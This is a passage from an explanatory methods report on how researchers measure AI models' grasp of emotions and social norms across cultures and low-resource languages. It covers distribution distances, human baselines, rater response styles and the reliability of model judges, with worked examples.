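| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 46.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 38.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 52.4% | 9.9% | 29.4% |

GPT-4o beat the constant answer by 31 points in English and 32 in Swahili, but only 15 in Japanese, which has far more text than Swahili. Claude barely beat the constant answer in Japanese. Dai and colleagues conclude that models have not learned enough about non-Western emotional norms, which fits the Japanese results. The Swahili results vary too much between models for one explanation. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored about half as high as the constant answer there, which may reflect poor Swahili comprehension. In a separate experiment, Gemma 3 27B matched 43%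 of the Swahili labels with Swahili prompts and 51% with English prompts, close to the 54% of English labels it matched with English prompts.

CEDAR also has a rough human baseline. Dai and colleagues compared the final labels with the choices of two extra native speakers per language, who each labelled 100 of the stories. For Swahili, agreement was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The models' errors therefore can't be explained just by the task being impossible.

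### What the winning label hides

High agreement with the final labels doesn't mean that everyone felt the same. Dai and colleagues found that in 6,477 of 8,162 combinations of story and language (79%), some annotators chose a valid label other than the winning one. *CULEMO* also discards such votes and lists this among its limitations.

Keeping only the most common answer hides how much speakers differ. Suppose that 40% of speakers would feel anger about an event, 30% sadness, 20% nothing in particular and 10% joy, and that a model always answers "anger". Measured against the most common answer, the model would be correct every time, while only 40% of the speakers would be.

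A distance between the two sets of answers shows the difference. The simplest one is the total variation distance:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the share of speakers who chose emotion $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's answers that did. For the example,

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(|0.4-1| + |0.3-0| + |0.2-0| + |0.1-0|) = 0.6$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. A distance of 0.6 means that 60% of the model's answers would have to change to match the speakers' answers. A second model that answered sadness 35% of the time, anger 30%, neutral 25% and joy 10% would have a distance of only 0.1, but a comparison of the most common answers alone would count it as wrong.

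The winning label can also depend on which annotators happen to be picked. If five were picked at random from this community, at least three would choose anger in 32% of samples and sadness in 16%. When sadness won, the test would mark "anger" as a mistake. In 45% of samples, no label would get three votes.

Researchers can estimate the share of a model's responses that give each answer by asking the same question many times or by asking the model directly for percentages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for percentages. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, this prompt's results were much closer to people's answers than those of another prompt style. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance for which 0 means identical, was 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for the other style.

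Distances between model and human answers, like accuracy, need to be compared with a baseline that always gives the same answer. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models repeat a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles under different conditions. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packets people bought, no model came closer to the human answers than a baseline that ignored the conditions and always gave the overall human distribution. Some models got the average right but were still further from the human answers than this baseline. For emotions, the equivalent baseline would predict the community's overall mix of labels for every event.

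### Comparing the speakers with themselves

To judge whether a distance of 0.6 is large, researchers compare it with a human baseline. They divide the speakers at random into two halves, measure the distance between the halves, and average this distance over many such divisions.

The baseline depends strongly on the number of speakers. For the invented community above, a standard approximation gives these average distances between two halves:

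| Speakers in total | Average distance between halves |
|---|---|
| 18 | about 0.31 |
| 100 | about 0.13 |
| 400 | about 0.07 |

With 18 speakers, a model at a distance of 0.3 would be as close to one half of the speakers as the other half is, but with 400 speakers that distance would be a clear mismatch. The model that always answers "anger" would stand out with either number of speakers.

The comparison is fair only if the model supplies as many answers as a half contains. A perfect model that gave thousands of answers would have an average distance of about 0.22 from nine speakers, less than the 0.31 between two groups of nine. The model would seem to represent the community better than the community's own members do, but only because a large sample has less random error. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) avoids this mistake. In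 200 random draws, it compares half of a group of survey respondents with simulated people, and the same half with an equally large sample of other real respondents.

*CULEMO* could not have used this method on individual events, because five votes per event are too few to split. The method is much better suited to studies with many speakers and few questions, such as psychologists' surveys.

### Social emotions on a six-point scale

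*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of this kind, in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Six models answered the same questions in the role of a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, 190 times each. English and Spanish are both high-resource languages, so the study offers a method and a warning rather than evidence about small communities.

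On a scale, the total variation distance misses something. If everyone answers 5, a model that always answers 6 and a model that always answers 1 both have a distance of 1. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the answers are:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{5} |F(k) - G(k)|$$

$F(k)$ is the share of people who answered $k$ or lower, and $G(k)$ is the share of the model's answers that are $k$ or lower. The model that answers 6 now has a distance of 1, and the one that answers 1 has a distance of 4.

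The Latin Americans in the survey expressed engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than disengaging ones, such as pride and anger. European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more strongly. All six models rated engaging emotions higher for both groups, so they were wrong about European Americans, who presumably wrote much more of the models' training text than Latin Americans did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training models to please their users may favour friendly emotions. If that is the reason, more text from a community would not fix the problem.

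The paper's list of emotions labels anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, the reverse of its main text. This is probably a printing error, since the researchers reproduced all the survey's original findings with their own method.

The models' answers were also far less varied than people's. To measure variety, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of answers:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

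If answers fall equally on three points of the scale, the result is 3, and if they all fall on one point, it is 1. In the invented example about anger, the speakers have 3.6 effective answers and the model has 1. In the study, people had about five and models about three:

| | United States | Mexico | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Average of the six models | 2.79 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

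Part of this gap comes from the design. The human answers came from hundreds of people with different lives, while the model answered 190 times from the same short description. A single European American who took the survey 190 times would not use the whole scale either. To test whether a model can reproduce a community's variety, researchers would have to vary the age, sex and background in the prompt. Raising the temperature left the variety of most models' answers much the same, and Qwen 3, whose answers gained the most variety, matched the human patterns less well.

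The answer format changed some results. When the researchers asked directly which of two people would be more expressive, four of the six models correctly chose the Latin American, compared with two on the rating scale. But when they asked which emotion a European American would express more strongly, five of the six still tended to choose the engaging one.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Researchers can also use ratings to test what models know about norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro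 had to estimate the average rating in each society.

Within a society, the estimates followed the survey closely, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But a model that gave all 90 societies the same ratings could also do well, because people nearly everywhere find laughter more suitable at a party than at a funeral.

Eriksson and colleagues therefore took one scenario at a time and tested whether the models could predict which societies accept it more. The average correlation with the survey fell to between 0.23 and 0.33. The models also understated the differences between societies. The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the survey's.

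Could errors in the survey explain the low correlations? To find out, Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents into two halves and correlated the halves' averages across societies. A half has fewer people than the full sample, so they adjusted the result with the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

For example, a correlation of 0.68 between halves of the sample gives a reliability of 0.81 for the full sample. The square root of that, 0.90, is the highest correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach, and it is also the average ceiling in the study. After corrections for noise in both the survey and the models' answers, the correlations were still only 0.26 to 0.40.

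The survey's samples were also not representative of their countries, and about 70% of respondents were students. But the students' averages hardly differed from the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its estimates.

GPT-5's average correlation depended heavily on the subject of the question. It was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. People probably write more about how cultures differ on kissing than on when it is polite to talk. A Hausa questionnaire with many items like the one about a lover's kiss in public could therefore make a model seem to know more about ordinary manners than it does.

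Sixteen of the societies were African, so the study has some bearing on low-resource languages, though most of the prompts were in English. The models made larger errors for less developed countries, but most or all of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each country's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. The researchers also measured how well the models reproduced each society's departures from the world average, and the models did about equally poorly for Africa and the West.

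### Telling Algeria from Saudi Arabia

A stricter test is whether a model can tell apart two societies that share a language. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each scenario that people in both countries rated, Eriksson and colleagues subtracted one country's average rating from the other's. They did the same with the model's estimates, then fitted a line to predict the model's difference from the surveyed difference. The line's slope measures how much of the surveyed difference the model reproduces.

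Suppose Algerians rate singing on a bus 1 point higher than Saudis do, and eating in a lecture half a point lower. A model that estimates differences of +1 and −0.5 has a slope of 1. A model that estimates +0.1 and −0.05 gets the directions right but only a tenth of the size, so its slope is 0.1. A model that gives both countries the same ratings has a slope of 0.

The four models' slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 with English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 with Arabic prompts. The models reproduced almost none of the difference, and prompting in Arabic did not help.

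A similar slope for 16 societies together was 0.28 to 0.45 in English and 0.38 to 0.57 in the local languages. Those languages included Kinyarwanda, used for Rwanda, but the published figures combine all 16 societies and don't show how the models did in Kinyarwanda alone. Part of the improvement may come from the languages themselves. If a model tends to give higher numbers in one language than in another, countries will look more different even if the model knows no more about them. The Arabic comparison doesn't have this problem because both countries share the language.

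Random error in the survey also lowers the slope. About a fifth of the variation between societies was noise, so a perfect model would have a slope of roughly 0.8 rather than 1. For two countries with similar norms, the slope would be even lower, because noise makes up more of the measured difference. A slope near zero is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against a model for Algeria and Saudi Arabia than for two very different countries.

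Comparing Hausa teachers in Nigeria and Niger in this way would require many more teachers than the 18 speakers in the Hausa study. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the average ratings of 18 teachers in each country would have a standard error of 0.5 points. That is nearly as large as the typical spread among all 90 societies, which was about 0.6 points, judging from the published ratios.

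## Asking speakers to rate and mark the model's outputs

With surveys and lists of emotions, researchers can only find mistakes they thought to ask about. When speakers rate the model's outputs, they can object to anything in them, including a dish, a form of address or a joke that no questionnaire mentions. The results depend on the task researchers give the speakers and on the speakers' rating habits, which have nothing to do with the model.

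### Four ways to ask for a judgment

Accepting or rejecting a text takes speakers the least effort. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) describes models that turn a formal notation for meaning into sentences in several languages, four of them Indigenous. Speakers of two of these four, Arápaho and Navajo, said that the output imitated the script fairly well but was nonsense. The researchers then cancelled the full human evaluation for all four languages, so speakers didn't have to score meaningless text. But speakers can't use a yes or no to show whether an answer is slightly odd or insulting.

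A score on a scale, often from 1 to 5, can show how bad an answer is, but one rater may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3.

Asking speakers to choose between two texts avoids that problem and can pick up small differences. Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, used this method for Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia. They trained one model on stories written by Claude and another on machine translations, then had people compare the two models' story endings, in random order and with the option of a draw. The raters slightly preferred the endings from the model trained on Claude's stories. A preference doesn't show that either ending was good, however. Comparing every pair of models also takes more ratings than scoring each one, with 15 per question instead of six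 when there are six models.

The slowest task is marking each faulty passage and explaining what is wrong with it. The Indian readers in the study by Bhagat and colleagues were paid for two hours to mark five stories of about 1,000 words each, or about 24 minutes per story if they used all the time.

| Task | What it detects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | unusable text | no degrees and no reasons |
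| Score on a scale | how good or bad a text seems | raters use the scale differently |
| Choose between two texts | small differences between models | both texts may be bad |
| Mark the passage and explain | where the fault is and why it is one | slow, and depends on how picky the reader is |

Researchers can combine these tasks, for example by having speakers reject the unusable texts, score the rest and mark a small sample.

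### Norms, tone and language need separate scores

Suppose a model answers as the teacher in Kano whose pupil has just said "Musa" without the title. "I would be furious for weeks" reflects the disrespect but probably exaggerates the feeling. "I would be delighted" misses the disrespect. "I will feeling insulted" may have the right norm and emotion but is ungrammatical. A speaker could reasonably give all three answers 2 out of 5, even though their faults differ.

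Asking speakers three questions would separate these faults. Would people here see the pupil's behaviour this way? Would they feel this emotion, this strongly, and show it this openly? Would they put it in these words?

Pranida and colleagues found that stories can score high on fluency but low on cultural relevance. They translated Indonesian stories with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the language and swapped in local names and food. Two raters per language gave the results a perfect 5.0 for fluency, but both raters agreed that a story was culturally relevant in only 14% of cases in Sundanese and 18% in Javanese.

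Under the guidelines, a story scored 0 if its cultural content was unsuitable or if it had none, so those low percentages don't show that the stories misrepresented anyone. A story about an ordinary day may well have no cultural content. A form for rating norms should therefore include the option "nothing here to judge".

Scores for different aspects of language can also diverge. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), speakers of Bashkir, a language of Russia, gave one model 2.94 for grammar but 3.82 for a separate criterion called "language". *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers language teaching in ten African languages, combines "linguistic and cultural accuracy" into one criterion, so a low score could reflect either bad grammar or a cultural error.

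Even when a form has a separate box for each quality, however, a speaker's judgment of one may affect their judgment of another. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native speakers read Japanese emails with the same content, some by native writers and some by learners. They marked the learners down most for fluency and least for solidarity, which is roughly how warm and close a writer seems. Clumsy Hausa could still make a model's output seem a little colder than its words are. One remedy is to have a speaker correct the grammar, without changing the feeling expressed, before other speakers rate the norm and the tone.

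### Marking 540 stories about India

Bhagat and colleagues ran an unusually large marking study, and they let readers decide what counted as a fault. They began with nine people in three focus groups and 15 more who worked individually, all from one Indian academic institution. Each person read at least three English stories that GPT-4 had set in their region, about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life, and highlighted whatever seemed wrong. The researchers sorted the comments under 18 headings and then merged these into seven categories:

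| Category | In the story | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a piece of Maharashtrian jewellery | Only the bride and groom wear it |
| Unlikely scenario | Someone plays the *dhol*, a drum, at a school's morning assembly | Schools don't usually do this |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people there prefer tea |
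| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli* floor art | The local art has its own name, *alpana* |
| Factual error | A character visits the Guntur Uppala Kambam market | No such market exists |
| Linguistic error | The narrator calls an aunt *Phuphaji* | The word means the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | Father Thomas is the priest of a temple | A priest with that name would serve in a church |

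None of the categories is about feelings. A reader who thought a bride was too cheerful about leaving her parents would have had to label this a cultural inaccuracy, an unlikely scenario, or "other". Some story prompts asked for emotional conflict, such as a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire, but the study still provides much better evidence about customs than about emotional tone. A repeat in another language should add a category for tone.

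For the main study, six models wrote 540 stories from 12 prompts. Each of the 108 readers had an hour of training and then marked five stories, partly in English and partly in their own language. They made 2,925 marks, or 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one mark.

The rate was much higher outside English. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, which the study classes as mid-resource, had 56% more marks than English stories. Stories in nine lower-resource languages, including Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many.

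But most of the extra marks were for poor language. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the mid-resource languages and 0.4 in the lower-resource ones. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to the stories having fewer culturally specific items, such as named dishes, garments and rituals. The typical lower-resource story had 11 fewer than the typical English one. The average was about 70 per story, so this is a drop of very roughly 15%, which seems too small to explain why cultural inaccuracies halved. Perhaps readers distracted by broken grammar noticed fewer cultural mistakes.

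The 88% figure counts a misspelt college name the same as a false claim about a wedding. A misspelling doesn't attribute anything to a community, so the share of stories that attributed something false to one is presumably lower.

Story length matters too, since a longer story has more room for mistakes. Bhagat and colleagues adjusted for this by also counting marks per sentence:

| Model | Marks per story | Marks per sentence | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability, 1 to 5 |
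|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 0.2 | 70 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 0.2 | 62 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 76 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 0.1 | 74 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 0.1 | 87 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 0.2 | 46 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

Llama had the fewest marks per story, but it also wrote the shortest stories. Dividing the number of cultural items per story by the published number of items per sentence gives about 22 sentences for a Llama story and 67 for a Gemma one. Llama also included the fewest cultural items and got a larger share of them wrong than Gemini did. A model can make fewer errors by writing stories that could happen anywhere, so researchers should report the amount of cultural content as well as the number of mistakes.

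GPT-4.1's 0.3 marks per sentence is about twice what its other figures imply. By the same arithmetic, its stories had about 40 sentences, and 5.8 marks in 40 sentences is about 0.15 per sentence. A few short stories with many mistakes could have raised the average, or the software may have miscounted sentences in some scripts.

Readers also rated how relatable each story was. The number of marks correlated only weakly with these ratings (-0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in the ranking of stories by relatability. Marks range from trivial faults to ones that ruin a story, so it would have helped to have readers say how serious each fault was. Bhagat and colleagues also turned the marks into quiz questions about the facts that the models had got wrong.

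### Mixing in texts that speakers wrote

The study included no stories by human writers, so its totals are hard to interpret. The guidelines told readers that AI systems had written the stories and asked them to mark anything wrong, awkward, out of place or clichéd, so they might also have marked several things in a story by a local author. If local authors averaged four marks per story, the models' average of 5.4 would be a fairly good result.

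The remedy is a blind human baseline, in which texts written by speakers are mixed in with the model's, without labels. The Hausa study also lacked one. A rater's fussiness or politeness will then affect the scores for both kinds of text, so the difference between the human and model scores is more informative than either score alone.

Pranida and colleagues used a similar design. Their raters judged 50 texts per language from each source, and a text counted as culturally relevant only if both raters said so.

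| Source of the stories | Sundanese | Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 96% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4% | 6% |

GPT-4o's 68% in Javanese seems to be about as good as the native speakers' result in the first row, although with 50 texts the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Without that comparison, 68% would look like a failure. The model's language was less convincing, scoring 4.2 for fluency in Sundanese and 4.5 in Javanese, while the native speakers' stories scored 5.0 in both.

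A perfect average over 50 texts is a little suspicious. Pranida and colleagues don't say whether the raters knew who had written what, or whether they had written some of the stories themselves. A second speaker had also checked the human stories, and those with unclear endings were removed. Researchers who repeat this should make sure nobody rates their own text, and should filter both the human and model texts or neither.

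Speakers may recognize the model's text even without labels. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, had 19 native speakers of nine languages try to tell human from machine text. They were right 87.6% of the time on average, with accuracies of 79.7% for Kazakh and 85.2% for Hindi. All worked or studied in language technology, so ordinary speakers would probably do worse. Most of the tests also showed a human text beside a machine text, which made the task easier. When they judged Arabic tweets one at a time, accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing.

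Some of the clues, such as bullet points, are easy to remove. Another clue was the machine text's lack of regional, cultural and religious detail. Researchers can't add that detail, because its absence is part of what they want to test.

Raters may score a text differently if they recognise whether a person or a model wrote it. In Chinese, Russian and Arabic, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to prefer human text when they could identify it and machine text when they couldn't. They suspect a bias towards fellow humans, but people who are good at spotting machine text may also be better at noticing its faults. To estimate how much recognition matters in a particular study, researchers can show texts one at a time, ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each one, and compare the scores with the guesses.

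The baseline also depends on who wrote it. For emotional questions from the Chinese site Zhihu, three of four raters preferred the model's answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean. A model that is kinder than strangers online may still not console someone the way a friend would.

### When two speakers disagree

If two speakers give different verdicts on the same answer, researchers need to know whether that is unusual. Suppose speakers A and B each judge 100 answers. Each accepts 80 of them, and they agree on 68:

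| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| A rejects | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement on 68% sounds respectable. But if B's verdicts had nothing to do with A's, B would still accept 80% of the 80 answers that A accepts, which is 64, and reject 20% of the 20 that A rejects, which is 4. That makes 68 agreements by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which also served to correct the models' emotion labels for chance, is

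$$\kappa = \frac{0.68 - (0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2)}{1 - (0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2)} = \frac{0.68 - 0.68}{0.32} = 0$$

If each speaker had accepted only 50 of the 100 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 68 agreements would give a kappa of 0.36. With 100 answers, a kappa of 0 has a margin of error of about 0.2.

Kappa can also understate agreement. If two speakers each accept 95 of 100 answers and agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16, because they reject so few answers. It is therefore best to publish the whole table with kappa.

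Researchers often use correlations to compare raters' scores on a scale, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the raters give the same scores. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), for example, reports the correlation between two raters' fluency scores in each language. If one rater gives three texts 5, 4 and 3 and the other gives them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is perfect even though they disagree on every text.

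For cultural relevance, Pranida and colleagues report kappas of 0.49 in Sundanese and 0.23 in Javanese in their appendix, but their main text gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6. The low Javanese agreement helps explain why native speakers' stories reached only 66%. If the two raters were equally strict and agreed no better than that on these stories, each must have accepted nearly 80% of them, so much of the shortfall came from requiring both to say yes.

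Low agreement may be noise from raters who are tired, careless or unsure what the question means. It may also mean that the community is divided and each rater is accurately reporting what people like them would think, in which case an average would hide the division.

Having each speaker rate some of the answers again a week or two later can show whether a disagreement is noise or a real difference. If A and B often contradict their own earlier verdicts, the problem is noise, and clearer questions or more training may help. If each repeats nearly all of their verdicts but they still disagree with one another, the difference is probably real. Researchers can then check whether it follows age, region or religion, and read the reasons the speakers gave.

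The reasons readers gave in the Indian study show how hard this can be with one reader per story. One reader objected that a teenager was unlikely to spend hours meditating and reflecting on her life, but another might know a teenager who does. Factual marks are also open to dispute. A participant in the early surveys denied that there is desert at the edge of Jodhpur, though many people call the city the gateway to the Thar Desert. Bhagat and colleagues accept that people may disagree about what counts as a mistake.

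The language of the texts can also affect how much raters agree. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), raters agreed less about English stories than about stories in Indonesian, Chinese or Arabic. The researchers suggest that raters had different expectations of English style and that expressions tied to a tradition sound less natural in translation. If so, some of the disagreement in an English-language test of Hausa culture may come from the use of English rather than from how the model portrays the culture.

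### Courtesy and other rating habits

People often tell visitors what they seem to want to hear. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this with 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In one experiment, an interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and said one used her new video player. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the phone with her player and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. When a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, 35 of 50 preferred the phone with her player and seven preferred the other, a ratio of 5 to 1.

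In another experiment, the researchers made one clip visibly worse. Only four of 50 drivers preferred it when the interviewer claimed neither phone, but 27 preferred it when the foreign interviewer claimed the phone playing it, and 18 did when a local interviewer claimed that phone.

These were brief conversations about video quality, and a written form with no interviewer present may produce less courtesy. But a foreign researcher who brings a chatbot to a village and asks whether its Hausa is good is in much the same position as the interviewers. It would be safer for a local person to collect the ratings and to say, truthfully, that they did not build the model and that criticism is useful. Pushing too hard for criticism would also bias the ratings, since people who believe their job is to find faults will find them.

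Other habits come from the scale itself. *Different styles, different times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) describes people who favour the ends of the scale, people who favour the middle and people who tend to agree with any statement. These habits differ between populations. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* notes that Americans may choose the ends of a scale more often than Japanese people do. According to *Clusters of cultures*, agreeing regardless of content is more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England, and among older and less educated people. A sample of village elders might therefore accept more of a model's answers than a sample of students, even if both groups had the same opinion of the answers.

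These habits are hard to predict in a community that nobody has studied. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* (2016) used data from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found that extreme answers were most common in cultures that favour self-reliance. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* (2014), a review, instead links extreme answers to collectivism, including in African cultures. So knowing that a community is "collectivist" doesn't help much in predicting how its members will use a five-point scale.

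The language of the questionnaire also affects how people answer. *Response styles in cross-national mail survey research* (Harzing, 2006), a study of 26 countries, found that people chose middle answers more often in English and extreme answers more often in their native language. The Hausa speakers rated ChatGPT's English sentences, and about a quarter of their ratings were the undecided 3. Some of those 3s may be due to the use of English rather than real indecision.

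Average scores from different languages are therefore not directly comparable. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, warn that a gap between countries' averages can partly reflect how people use the scale. A model that scores 3.9 with Hausa raters and 3.4 with Igbo raters may be no better at representing Hausa culture than Igbo culture.

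The human baseline helps here as well, because each rater scores both kinds of text. For each rater, researchers can calculate

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}} - \bar{x}_{\text{speakers}}}{s}$$

where the two averages are the scores that this person gave to the model's texts and to the speakers' texts, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the person's scores. Someone who likes the ends of the scale might average 2.8 for the model and 4.4 for the speakers, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Someone who stays near the middle might average 3.0 and 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For both, $d$ is -1. The correction can't rescue a rater who politely gives everything a 5, since there is then no variation left to work with.

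Some raters tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. To account for this, researchers can reverse the wording of half the statements, so that "A Hausa teacher would say this" alternates with "No Hausa teacher would say this". Asking raters to choose between two texts avoids the problem because neither option means "agree".

A fluent, reasonable reply from the model may also sway a rater who has no firm opinion about how a trader should answer a customer. Having speakers write their own answers first, as Ahmad and colleagues did, gives them something to compare the reply with. But it could also make them stricter, because they may start to treat their own answer as the correct one. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign half of the speakers to write their answers before rating and the other half to write them after. If the first group accepts 40% of the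 model's answers and the second accepts 60%, the order of the tasks accounts for the 20-point difference.

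## Letting a model stand in for the speakers

If a speaker needs two minutes to read and score an answer, scoring 3,000 answers takes 100 hours, or 300 if three speakers score each one. Many researchers use a language model as an automatic judge instead because it is far faster and cheaper. The smallest communities have the fewest potential raters, so an automatic judge is most attractive for the languages it probably handles worst.

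Researchers often don't check whether the judge's scores are accurate. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used judges on text in several languages or in a low-resource one. Eight never compared the judge with people or with known correct answers, and three of those eight were scoring low-resource languages. Some of the others checked the judge only on easier cases. One group built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

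### What a judge is told to do

The prompt for a model judge looks much like the instructions for a human rater. *AFRILANGTUTOR* prints the one it used with GPT-5.2. The prompt describes the model as a skilled evaluator of language tutoring and supplies a question and an answer. The model must give a score of 1, 3, 5 or 7 on each of four qualities, with a short reason in English before each score. The prompt also includes criteria for each score. For linguistic and cultural accuracy, a 7 requires language that sounds native and includes details such as the proper Amharic honorifics, while a literal translation that is technically correct but socially awkward gets a 3.

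These descriptions list what the judge should look for but don't supply the knowledge it needs. A judge that lacks information about which honorific a pupil should use for a teacher in Amharic can't detect the wrong one, and may still generate a convincing reason for its score.

Model judges also have biases unrelated to culture. The survey mentions three that researchers found in English: favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own writing. Researchers can reduce the last two by swapping the order of the answers and not letting a model judge itself.

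Researchers check a model judge by having speakers score some of the same outputs under the same instructions. They need both the correlation between the two sets of scores and the difference between their averages, because a judge can rank the outputs well but score them all too high, or match the speakers' average but give high scores to the wrong outputs.

### Ukrainian answers to people in distress

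Chorna designed SPLIT to compare emotional support in English and Ukrainian. It has 500 messages, 100 each about stress, panic, loneliness, internal displacement and tension. GPT-4o wrote the messages. The Ukrainian versions came mainly from machine translation, and a native speaker checked 75. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B answered every message in both languages, for a total of 3,000 answers.

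Three judges (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) scored the answers from 1 to 5 on empathy, naturalness and cultural grounding. Cultural grounding meant taking the user's language and cultural background into account. Chorna averaged their scores and compared the averages with the scores of one native Ukrainian speaker, fluent in English, who rated 300 randomly chosen answers.

The results for cultural grounding went in opposite directions:

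| Model | Speaker, English | Speaker, Ukrainian | Judges, English | Judges, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |

The speaker rated Gemini and LLaMA much worse at cultural grounding when they switched to Ukrainian, but the judges rated both better. Someone who had only the judges' scores would conclude that these models serve Ukrainians better than English speakers.

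The judges also missed most of the decline in naturalness. The speaker rated LLaMA 3.92 in English but 2.16 in Ukrainian, noting clichés and overly formal, translated phrases. The judges' rating fell only from 3.73 to 3.58.

On the 300 answers that both had scored, the agreement was weak:

| Quality | Correlation | Typical size of the difference | Judges' average minus speaker's |
|---|---|---|---|
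| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.72 | +0.28 |
| Naturalness | 0.15 | 0.81 | +0.51 |
| Cultural grounding | −0.10 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

If the speaker is right, the judges' scores for cultural grounding, averaged over the three models, were about 0.8 too low in English and 0.6 too high in Ukrainian. These large errors nearly cancel out when the two languages are combined, which is why the last row shows only −0.11.

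Combining the languages also makes the correlation look lower than it probably is. From English to Ukrainian, the speaker's average fell by 0.7 and the judges' average rose by 0.7. These opposite shifts lower the overall correlation even if the judges and the speaker tended to rate the same answers highly within each language. A rough calculation from the published averages and errors suggests a correlation of about 0.2 within each language, which is still weak but no weaker than the correlation for empathy.

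In Ukrainian, the judges did rank the three models in the same order as the speaker on all three qualities, with DeepSeek first and LLaMA last. But their scores were much closer together. The gap between DeepSeek and LLaMA in cultural grounding was 1.58 points for the speaker and 0.31 for the judges.

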